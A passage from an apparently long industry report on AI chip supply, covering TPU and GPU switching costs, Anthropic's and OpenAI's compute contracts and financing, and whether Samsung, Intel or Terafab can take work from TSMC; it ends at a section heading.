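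Ibarra and colleagues say that a model that fits the grid well takes weeks to adapt, while one that fits poorly may need new low-level code before it can match a GPU. Adapting the first model for TorchTPU took hundreds of engineering hours. On a small test model, tuning how the software divided data into blocks raised output by 49 percent.

This cost matters less to a large developer. If TPUs cut inference spending by 19 percent, a company that spends $1 billion a year on inference would save $190 million, enough to pay for many engineers. A company that spends $1 million would save $190,000, which might not cover even one. Large developers are therefore the most likely to switch when GPUs are scarce.

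Moving between generations of TPU is easier than switching between TPUs and GPUs. The basic layout has not changed since v2, and Google says that code written for Ironwood in JAX or PyTorch also runs on the eighth generation. Nvidia's customers have a similar advantage when they buy its next GPU, so users of either chip have a reason to stay with it.

### Do TPUs diversify supply?

TPUs give AI developers an alternative to Nvidia's designs and prices. If Nvidia delays a product or raises its prices, a developer whose software runs on both chips can buy more TPUs. A design fault in one company's chip would not affect the other's. Google's systems also avoid some of Nvidia's bottlenecks, such as its supply of switch chips.

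Making more TPUs does not increase the total supply of AI accelerators if wafers or memory are the limit. If TSMC gives more N3 wafers to Google's partners, Nvidia can't use those wafers for Rubin.

TPUs also do not seem to use scarce memory much more efficiently than GPUs. Ironwood and the B200 have the same amount of HBM, and in the heavy-load test Ironwood processed only 5 percent more tokens than the B200. In the faster service it processed about 14 percent fewer, judging by the costs per hour and per token. Ironwood's advantage in these tests was its lower price, which does not help the industry get more computing power from the same memory.

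The two supply chains were more separate in 2025, when Ironwood and Nvidia's main GPUs used different kinds of wafer and packaging. A shortage could therefore affect only one of the companies, as the CoWoS-L shortage did. Nvidia's move to N3 with Rubin has removed much of that separation. Memory still differs somewhat, since the eighth-generation TPUs use HBM3E and Nvidia wants faster HBM4 for Rubin, but the same three companies make both types.

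Adding MediaTek or Marvell as a design partner does not change this, because they also depend on TSMC. Google would gain a more independent supply only by moving some manufacturing elsewhere, which it has begun to do with Intel for packaging.

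## Which AI developers obtain accelerators, and by what route

Chip designers and their partners order wafers from TSMC. Most AI developers buy, rent or commission accelerators from one of those companies instead of ordering from TSMC themselves. The route also affects who loses money if the chips arrive and there is no demand for them.

### Five routes to computing power

| Route | Examples | Who orders from TSMC | Who bears most of the risk of idle chips |
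|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | Google, Amazon, Meta | a design partner or the company's own chip unit | the company itself |
| Buying GPUs | Meta, cloud companies | Nvidia or AMD | the buyer, after delivery |
| Renting from a cloud company | OpenAI from Oracle, Anthropic from Microsoft | the designer of the rented chip | the cloud company, unless the tenant has promised a minimum payment |
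| Buying or leasing TPUs | Anthropic | mainly Broadcom | Anthropic, with part passed to Broadcom and lenders |
| Commissioning a custom chip | OpenAI | Broadcom | OpenAI |

Designing its own chip gives a company the most control, but it takes two to three years and pays off only in large volumes. Google and Amazon can rent surplus chips to cloud customers, while OpenAI has no obvious outside customer for the chip it is developing with Broadcom. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to install 10 gigawatts of these accelerators between late 2026 and the end of 2029. Developers often measure deals in gigawatts of electric power because they don't yet know which chips they will get in later years.

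GPUs are easier to rent out again if the buyer's plans change, because much AI software already runs on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has mostly rented its GPUs. In July 2026 it agreed to buy some from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

### Anthropic's TPU agreements

Anthropic's TPU deals are the best documented of any outside customer's. Google Cloud (2025) announced in October that Anthropic would have access to up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, and that well over a gigawatt of capacity would come into use in 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* described the deal as Google reserving a large share of its future TPU supply for an outside developer.

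In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of newer TPUs, starting in 2027. Broadcom said in a securities filing that this would be about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the gigawatt due in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Anthropic's annualised revenue had by then passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

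By September, Broadcom expected Anthropic's demand to be 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026). The October 2025 deal implies more than a kilowatt per chip, so 5 gigawatts would power fewer than 5 million TPUs. If all 5 gigawatts are new in 2027 and TSMC can supply the wafers, Anthropic might take up to about half of the 8.8 to 10.7 million TPUs forecast for that year.

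Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering, published in October 2026, shows that it has committed to a five-year lease of TPUs at a total rent of $125.2 billion, before interest. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the lease belongs to a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The company wants to depend less on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI and could put their own needs first in a shortage.

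Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of the rent, about a third, by letting Anthropic pay with notes, which are promises to pay later, rather than by lending it cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9 percent a year, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate rises to 13 percent on notes that Anthropic issues while it is in breach of the agreement.

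The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and some kinds of default could make much of the remaining rent due at once. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest.

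Broadcom has taken on other risks for Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying and the company could not find another customer to lease the TPUs, Broadcom might have to repay most of the lenders. TSMC is not a party to these loans, but it is exposed to the size of Broadcom's future orders.

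### What Anthropic has to pay

Announced totals mix money that Anthropic must pay with money that it may never spend:

| Agreement | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google, to 2033 | at least $121.3bn | owed regardless of use |
| Amazon, to 2036 | at least $110.0bn | owed regardless of use |
| Microsoft, to 2033 | at least $44.9bn | owed regardless of use, but Anthropic can cancel some undelivered capacity |
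| TPU lease, five years | $125.2bn | committed rent |
| SpaceXAI, to 2029 | up to $120.5bn | either side can cancel from early 2027 |
| More TPU capacity, 2028–31 | $125–150bn | estimate that depends on delivery, deployment and prices |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts for the three cloud companies, which reflect an amended filing from November. The terms in the table come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic can end the cloud agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. The cloud agreements and the TPU lease total about $401 billion.

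The SpaceXAI contracts are much easier to end. SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December to the end of June, less than a fifth of the headline figure. Because SpaceXAI can also give notice, Anthropic cannot count on having these GPUs in 2028.

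Press totals for Anthropic's compute deals range from $517 billion, in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, to $671.5 billion, in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), because they count different things. AIStockWire includes contracts at their maximum value and lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable.

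Some of Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement from March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more, partly depending on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon bought $5 billion and will add up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. This financing helps a young company make commitments that otherwise only the richest technology firms could make. It also means that a fall in demand for Claude would reduce both the suppliers' income from computing capacity and the value of their shares.

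Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave far more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.6 billion on computing power and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. If revenue had been half as large, the same computing bill would have used up 97 percent of it.

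### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has signed even larger contracts, but outsiders know less about them because it has not published a prospectus. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in November 2026:

- About $300 billion is for Oracle, under the data-centre programme called Stargate.
- $250 billion is for Microsoft's Azure cloud.
- Roughly $138 billion is for Amazon, if Anthropic's $110 billion minimum explains the rest of Amazon's $248 billion from the two developers.

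Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed the cancellation terms for most of this spending, so it is unclear how much is committed. The contracts spread OpenAI's business over three data center providers, which protects it if one falls behind on construction but protects it less against a chip shortage, since all three ultimately depend on TSMC.

Meta relies less on other companies' clouds. It runs its own data centres, fills them mainly with GPUs and makes its own MTIA accelerator in smaller numbers. AIStockWire found $65.2 billion of contracts for Meta to buy computing power from other companies. In November 2025, the press reported that Meta and Google were discussing a deal for Meta to rent TPUs in 2026 and install them in its own data centres from 2027. The talks showed Meta's interest in an alternative to Nvidia but did not reserve any chips.

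### Who has the world's AI computing power

Contracts are a poor guide to who has the most computing power today, because much of the capacity they cover does not exist yet and a company like Google can supply itself. Epoch AI estimates the world total by adding up the accelerators that designers have sold and converting them into a common unit, such as the Nvidia H100. On this measure, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the amount sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

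Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's figures for July 2026. More than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, had capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or about 27 percent of the AI computing power in use worldwide. This implies a worldwide total of around 44 million H100s, which is a rough figure because some of the sites were unfinished. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, would have added between 4 and 5 percent to that total.

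The other 73 percent is outside these giant sites, so counting the best-known data centres misses most of the world's capacity. The chips are also hard to assign to companies, because the owner and the user are often different. A TPU that Google owns and Anthropic rents counts towards Google's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use. Google's share of TSMC's packaging is therefore only a rough guide to how much computing power Google's own researchers have.

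Estimates of use have to rely on what companies disclose about their deals. 22V Research estimated from Anthropic's announcements that the company's capacity could grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, though the timing is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. It found eighteen relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not name it in the prospectus.

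### What remains for smaller buyers

The largest developers are taking capacity from small cloud companies as well as big ones. Besides its deal with Akamai, Anthropic has a contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs. It has also signed a twenty-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky. A start-up that wants a few hundred GPUs for three months has to compete with customers of this size.

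In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist GPU cloud they knew for a small cluster, and none had one available. They also found that the price of renting GPUs without a long contract was still rising, even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Rental prices for old chips usually fall as faster ones arrive, so the rise is good evidence of a shortage. The lack of small clusters also suggests a shortage, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from a single research firm's inquiries.

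When accelerators are scarce, smaller cloud companies earn more from their old GPUs and have little trouble finding customers to rent them. But they have trouble getting the next generation, because Nvidia supplies its larger customers first.

Even a large developer can have too few accelerators. The Information reports that demand for Claude's coding and office tools surprised Anthropic in 2026, and that the company scrambled to find more capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more chips. The cloud companies are short of capacity too. Thompson's article in Stratechery quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all described demand that matched or exceeded the capacity they could build. When a cloud company can't supply every customer, it probably favours those committed to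 multi-year minimum payments over those who pay by the hour.

Universities mostly depend on small grants of cloud time or on public machines. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, each roughly as powerful as an H100, and its users share it among many projects. The 60 or so data centres on Epoch AI's list average about 200,000 H100 equivalents, nearly 37 times Isambard-AI's capacity. Governments can afford larger machines, but they buy from the same chip designers and face the same wait.

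### How far chips decide who leads

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence that computing power alone does not determine which developer has the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations.

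backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that the limit covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, as well as the first stage. A reply notes that Kaplan's "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

A short calculation shows how little of a big developer's hardware such a run needs:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

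An Ironwood TPU has a peak speed of 2.307 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a plausible assumption, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 30 million chip-hours. A million Ironwoods would finish it in about 30 hours. At the estimated cost of $1.21 per chip-hour for an outside buyer, the run would cost about $36 million, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing power in the second quarter of 2026.

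Anthropic therefore needs most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments rather than for the final training of its models. The need for experiments is why Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test a new method to know whether it works, and a company with more chips can test more methods at a useful scale.

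Chips and algorithms are also hard to separate because some methods greatly improve efficiency only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A method might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. The larger run starts with 100,000 times as much computing power, and the method raises its effective advantage to about 364,000 times. A small laboratory that tested the method might conclude that it was hardly worth using.

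Public rankings of training runs don't establish which developer is ahead. The highest estimate of training compute in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None is from Anthropic, although Kaplan says the company's smaller runs produced models that advanced the frontier. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

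SpaceXAI's contracts with Anthropic are another sign that owning chips is not enough. SpaceX trains and runs its own AI models, yet it rents GPUs to a competitor for billions of dollars a month. It may have had more chips than its own products could use. Anthropic did not have enough to fully serve its customers. For a developer short of chips, access to them determines how fast the business can grow, and the revenue from that growth pays for more chips.

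A good algorithm could still let a smaller group catch up with last year's best models. The chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost $36 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford if it can find the capacity. This worries backslashN because some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring only the largest clusters. Public research faces a higher barrier. If Isambard-AI also achieved 40 percent of its peak speed, it would need about a year and a half to complete the same run, and nobody else could use it during that time.

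## Whether Samsung, Intel or new entrants can take the work

AI developers could get more accelerators if chip designers could send some orders to a manufacturer other than TSMC. Samsung and Intel come closest to TSMC's technology, and Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a chip factory. China's SMIC is not a realistic option for US designers, because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines. By early December 2026, neither Samsung nor Intel had announced an order for the main processor die of a TPU or an Nvidia GPU, but both had won smaller jobs that could lead to one.

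### Why a design is hard to move

Engineers first describe a chip's logic in code, and most of that code would work at any foundry. The physical design is tied to one process:

- Each process has design rules, such as how thin a wire can be and how close two wires can run. Intel's 18A process also supplies power from the back of the wafer, while TSMC's N3 supplies it from the front, so engineers would have to lay out the wiring again.
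- Designers build chips from libraries of ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, small memories and the connections to HBM. A library fits only one process, so the designer has to license or develop a new set.
- Engineers have to verify the new layout's timing, power use and heat, then order new masks and test sample chips.
- The new fab has no experience with the chip, so its yield will probably start lower.
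- The dies have to fit the package. TechSpot notes that package designs built around Intel's technology are not directly compatible with the CoWoS-L that Nvidia uses.

Moving a chip design between related processes at the same foundry is much easier than moving it to another foundry. TSMC's A13 process, due in 2029, can use designs made under the design rules of A14, its 1.4-nanometre process due in 2028. A13 shrinks the layout to 97 percent of its width and height, which reduces the area by about 6 percent.

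On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei estimated that changing foundries takes about five years. That is probably high, because Wei has an interest in making the move sound difficult and his figure includes the time to prepare factory capacity. In June 2026, Google was reportedly discussing a TPU component with Samsung for production in 2028 at the earliest. This suggests that about two years can be enough for a new chip designed for the second foundry from the start.

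Companies rarely publish what such a move costs. The OECD puts the cost of designing a new accelerator at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a move probably costs no more than that because it reuses the logic. If it costs $200 million, it adds $100 to the cost of each chip when spread over 2 million chips, which Google or Nvidia could easily afford, but $4,000 when spread over 50,000.

For the largest designers, time is a bigger obstacle than money. Google now aims to release a new TPU every six months, so an existing TPU that took two years to move to a second foundry would be several generations old when production began there. Bringing in a second foundry makes more sense for a future chip, or for one part of it.

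### Samsung

Samsung already makes 2-nanometre chips, but the known ones are mostly small, which suits a process with many defects. They include its own Exynos 2600 phone processor, according to a Korean report cited in Notebookcheck's *MediaTek unveils 2nm chip with TSMC technology*. TweakTown's *Chinese crypto-mining manufacturers order next-gen 2nm GAA chips from Samsung Foundry* reported orders from MicroBT and Canaan, with deliveries expected in late 2026.

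Low yield would not necessarily stop Samsung from making accelerators during a shortage, although TechInsights and Counterpoint Research both see it as the company's main weakness. If the die yield in the earlier worked example were 40 percent instead of 67 percent, the silicon in each accelerator would cost about $1,640 instead of $980, a small increase compared with the price of the finished chip. Unpredictable yield would be a more serious problem, because the designer has to order matching amounts of memory and packaging in advance.

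Samsung's largest known foundry customer for advanced AI chips is Tesla. SamMobile (2026) puts the contract for Tesla's AI6 chip at $16.5 billion. The contract runs through 2033, and Samsung will make the chip at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, according to DQIndia. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, TSMC takes in $16.5 billion in about a month.

Tesla is also a rare example of a customer using two foundries for one chip. Elon Musk said in 2025 that TSMC would make the AI5, the AI6's predecessor, but Tesla later ordered some from Samsung too. If both make the chip, Tesla has to pay for two physical designs.

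Samsung has reportedly also won an order from Nvidia for the Groq 3, a processor for running language models. The order would give Samsung experience with data-centre AI chips, although TSMC still makes Nvidia's main GPUs.

Samsung's reported talks with Google cover only part of a chip. According to Shaik (2026), Samsung could use its 2-nanometre process to make the component that connects the processor to memory in the tenth-generation TPU, known as Icefish. TSMC would make the main computing die on its 1.4-nanometre process. The crypto exchange MEXC reported that the talks were preliminary, the companies had not reached an agreement and Icefish was still in design.

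A deal would free some TSMC wafers for other chips, but Google could not finish an Icefish without TSMC's die. Splitting the chip also creates new risks. Particle.news' *Google Seeks Samsung for Icefish I/O Die* lists packaging, the connection to HBM, coordination between the companies and the yield of the finished product. If either foundry falls behind, the other's dies have to wait.

In July 2026, Anthropic was reportedly considering Samsung for both the 2-nanometre manufacturing and the packaging of its own AI accelerator, according to TrendForce's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (2026). Anthropic was still deciding what the chip should do, so production is probably years away.

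Samsung can offer customers memory as well as chip manufacturing, which TSMC cannot. TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese report that Samsung had promised MediaTek priority access to phone memory if MediaTek moved some wafer orders from TSMC. MediaTek responded by calling TSMC its most important long-term partner. A similar offer might tempt an accelerator designer more, since Samsung is one of three makers of HBM, but no such deal is known.

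### Intel's 18A and 14A

Intel's 18A process is in production, mainly for Intel's own Panther Lake PC chips and Clearwater Forest server chips. In November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the yield was 70 percent. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) points out that Tan did not say which measure of yield he meant.

The missing detail matters because yield depends on the size of the die:

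| If the 70% is for a die of | Implied defects per cm² | Yield of an 800 mm² accelerator die |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 0.36 | about 6% |
| 400 mm² | 0.09 | 49% |
| 800 mm² | 0.045 | 70% |

These figures use the Poisson formula. If the defects cluster as in the earlier example, the 6 percent becomes about 12 percent. PC processors have much smaller dies than accelerators, so 70 percent could be good enough for a PC chip and still far too low for a large GPU.

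Tan also announced the first outside customer for 18A, without naming it. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that accepts designs made for 18A. 18A-P entered risk production in June, when a foundry makes small batches to prove that a process works. 권 (2026), in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"*, expects full-scale production from 2027.

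It is unclear how the new customer differs from Socionext, a Japanese chip designer that said in August it would use 18A-P. Reports also link Apple to the process, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal. In *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, 박 (2026) considers it too early to estimate the revenue because Intel has not disclosed the volume or production date of the November contract.

Intel has manufactured little for other companies. Its foundry division had revenue of $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but only $174 million, about 3 percent, came from outside customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*. The rest came from Intel's own product divisions. The foundry lost $10.3 billion in 2025.

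Intel's foundry lost less in the third quarter of 2026 than the $2.4 billion it lost in the first, according to Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026). But the foundry also has to supply Intel's own processors, and Tan said that making more Xeon server chips was an immediate priority, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Accelerator designers might therefore have to compete with Intel's own products for wafers, as they compete with phone makers at TSMC.

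Intel's next process, 14A, has no record of volume production. Its best-known prospective user is Tesla, through the factory project Terafab.

The US government strengthened Intel's finances in August 2025 by agreeing to take a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised Intel in grants and for a secure chip programme. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business. TweakTown's *Google orders Intel Foundry to produce over three million TPUs for 2028* counts the government's investment and one from the Japanese group SoftBank among the successes of Tan's turnaround.

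The stake makes Intel less likely to sell or abandon its foundry, which matters to a customer planning a chip for 2028. But it cannot by itself fix the yield, and the $8.9 billion is less than the foundry lost in 2025.

### How Intel's packaging differs from CoWoS

Intel is closer to becoming a second source for packaging than for wafers. Its embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) method places small silicon bridges in the substrate, the board under the chips, only where two dies need to connect. The original form of CoWoS instead puts all the dies on one large silicon interposer, which carries the signals between them. CoWoS-L uses small bridges, as EMIB does, but puts them in a separate layer between the dies and the substrate.

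Small bridges waste less silicon because they fit better on a round wafer. Intel claims that EMIB uses about 90 percent of the available area, compared with 60 percent for large interposers. The interposer figure is similar to the result in the earlier worked example, where 13 or 14 interposers cover about half of a wafer.

Analysts at Bernstein estimate that Intel's EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for TSMC's CoWoS on a chip like Nvidia's Rubin. They caution that Intel has no production record with outside customers to check the estimate against.

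In standard EMIB, current has to take a longer path around each bridge through the substrate, which adds resistance. This is acceptable for many server processors but not for accelerators with the newest HBM. EMIB-T, a newer version, sends power straight up through the bridges. Intel planned to begin introducing it in its factories in 2026.

SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, is testing whether its memory works reliably with Intel's EMIB packaging. Success would especially help Intel win GPU orders. Tom's Hardware expects companies whose accelerators need less memory bandwidth, such as Google and Meta, to adopt EMIB first.

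TSMC has more experience with very large packages. According to 张's transcript, Wei said in October that the company was already mass-producing packages five times the size of a lithography field, and believed that no other company could. Intel says its EMIB-T design can hold more than 12 dies, each the size of a lithography field, but that doesn't show that Intel has produced such packages.

By June 2026, no named outside AI customer was using EMIB in volume production. In November, Intel (2026) announced that Microsoft would use it in chips for its Azure cloud. The companies did not name the chips or give a production date.

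Nvidia is evaluating Intel for a 2028 processor that would join four GPU dies, but has not placed an order. HotHardware's *Intel Foundry Challenges TSMC Dominance With Massive Google AI Chip Order* cites an unconfirmed DIGITIMES report that Intel might handle up to 25 percent of the packaging for Nvidia's Feynman generation, plus part of a secondary die. TSMC would still make the main GPU die.

CoWoS has two main stages. The packager first mounts the dies and memory on an interposer wafer, then cuts up the wafer and attaches each piece to a substrate. TSMC does most of the first stage itself and sends part of the second, along with some testing, to specialist contractors such as ASE and Amkor. Adding capacity at these contractors can relieve a shortage of assembly or testing, but it does not help if TSMC's interposer lines are the bottleneck.

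### The reported Google order

In June 2026, The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028. Neither company has confirmed the order, which probably covers only packaging.

News reports often described Google's order with Intel as one to "manufacture" the chips, but Quartz (2026) reports that Google had spent months testing Intel's packaging before placing it. Bloomberg said it was unclear how much Google would rely on Intel for wafer production rather than packaging, according to ServerNews' *Google заказала у Intel изготовление 3 млн TPU* (2026). Tan's announcement in November that Intel had signed its first outside 18A customer also points to packaging, because if Google had ordered 18A wafers in June, it would already have been that customer. This reasoning doesn't hold if the customer Tan announced was Google.

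Reuters could not verify the report, and neither Intel nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, immediately responded to the news agency, according to The Standard's *Alphabet taps Intel to make three million in house chips*. Intel's silence is weak evidence either way because, as Wccftech's *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer* notes, the company leaves customers to announce their own deals.

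MediaTek, one of Google's design partners, gives the report some support. It denied that it would use only EMIB-T for its next project but said it had added Intel as a packaging supplier alongside TSMC, according to Zafar's *MediaTek Says Intel & TSMC Are Crucial Partners For Packaging*.

The order would cover about half of the TPUs made in 2028 under a Morgan Stanley forecast cited by TrendForce, or 20 to 25 percent under Fubon's forecast of 12 to 15 million.

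Using CoWoS to package 3 million chips the size of Ironwood would take about 220,000 wafers, or 18,500 a month. That is 28 percent of the CoWoS capacity TSMC had at the end of 2025, so Intel's help with packaging would significantly reduce the load on TSMC.

The TPUs would also need about 220,000 processor wafers. If Intel only packages the chips, those wafers would have to come from another foundry, almost certainly TSMC. Three million chips the size of Ironwood would take more than a month of the output of TSMC's entire N3 family in mid-2026. Bloomberg described 3 million chips as a month's output or less for a large plant, which may be true of small chips.

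The order would be worth about $1.5 billion to Intel, assuming a price of $500 per package. That is less than a tenth of the 2025 revenue of Intel's foundry business, but about twice what outside customers would pay the business in a year at the early 2026 rate.

### Terafab

Tesla and SpaceX plan to build Terafab in Texas. Yu (2026) writes in *Inside Terafab* that it is meant to secure computing power for the two companies and Musk's AI business. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports an initial investment of $16.8 billion and 100 million square feet of planned manufacturing space.

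Terafab's initial investment is too small for the size of its plan. A single leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone is nearly four times that investment. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) mentions a possible expansion to $119 billion, with test chips in 2027 and a broader 2028 timeline. These targets come from a local news site and are not evidence of progress.

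Terafab plans to license Intel's 14A process, and Musk's team would build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). The site would make, package and test processors and memory. Terafab had reportedly begun ordering equipment from ASML and other toolmakers by October. ASML expects supply to be short until at least the end of 2028, so a new buyer may have to wait for EUV machines.

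TSMC's possible role is unsettled. HardverFokusz.hu reported on 8 October that TSMC would not license its technology but might help build and maintain the plant in return for leasing some of the plant's capacity. A week later, Wei confirmed the talks about using Terafab's capacity. He left open who would own the fabs but insisted that TSMC operate them.

This condition conflicts with the plan for Musk's team to run the plant with Intel's process. TSMC could run some of the site's fabs and Terafab the others. TSMC's fabs would then add capacity, but chip designers would still depend on TSMC. Only the fabs using Intel's process would offer a supply independent of TSMC, and a new team would have to make an unproven process work at scale.

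### How TSMC answers the competition

Wei told analysts in July that there was "no shortcut" to becoming a leading foundry. Wei argued that government support and money help but cannot replace technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust. Wei also quoted a customer as saying that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from a 7-Eleven, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can go to another store.

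Wei has been more relaxed about packaging. When asked in July about the growing interest in EMIB-T, he welcomed it and said he hoped it would succeed, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. This is good evidence that TSMC does not see Intel's packaging as an immediate threat to its main business.

TSMC is also trying to keep customers for the next generation. In October, Wei said that more customers were involved in developing A14 than had been involved in N2 at the same stage. An analyst suggested that TSMC was falling behind because it would not adopt High-NA EUV machines, which print finer detail, until 2030. Wei replied that by then the technology would be mature and its cost suitable for mass production.

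### How the options compare

| Option | Process quality | Proven volume | Likely date for AI work | Packaging | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 2 nm | yield still too low for many large orders | small chips | 2028 or later for Google's part | Samsung's own | Tesla committed; Google and Anthropic in talks |
| Intel 18A-P | 70% yield claimed for 18A, measure unknown | 18A in Intel's own chips | 2027 at the earliest | EMIB | Socionext and one unnamed company |
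| Intel 14A | unproven | none | 2028 at the earliest | EMIB | Tesla, through Terafab |
| Intel EMIB | good in Intel's own chips; EMIB-T is new | no named outside AI customer by June 2026 | 2027–28 | – | Microsoft confirmed; Google reported |
| Terafab | depends on 14A or TSMC | none | 2028 target | planned on site | Tesla and SpaceX |

EMIB is the most likely of these to help accelerator designers before 2029, because they can adopt it while TSMC continues to make their processor dies. Those dies would still need TSMC's wafers, so EMIB cannot relieve a wafer shortage there. Samsung looks like the stronger second source for whole chips, since it has a large AI contract with a named customer and already makes 2-nanometre chips. Intel could overtake Samsung if the 70 percent yield applies to large dies.

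Much of this capacity would arrive in 2028, when TSMC also expects to have several new N3 fabs and hopes the shortage will begin to ease. Designers may then be less willing to pay for a second source, so Samsung and Intel need firm commitments before they build.

Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*, reported on 4 December that some of Intel's customers were considering buying shares in the company or paying in advance to secure capacity. Intel's finance chief said the company did not need the money. Such a deal would still help Intel, because a customer that had already paid would lose more by going back to TSMC.

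## What concentration in chip supply does to competition

Chip designers will have few real alternatives to TSMC for processor wafers until about 2028, so the company can charge well above its costs. TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's transcript of TSMC's October call. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Competition authorities in several countries are examining whether Nvidia owes its position partly to unfair conduct.

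### Three layers of market power

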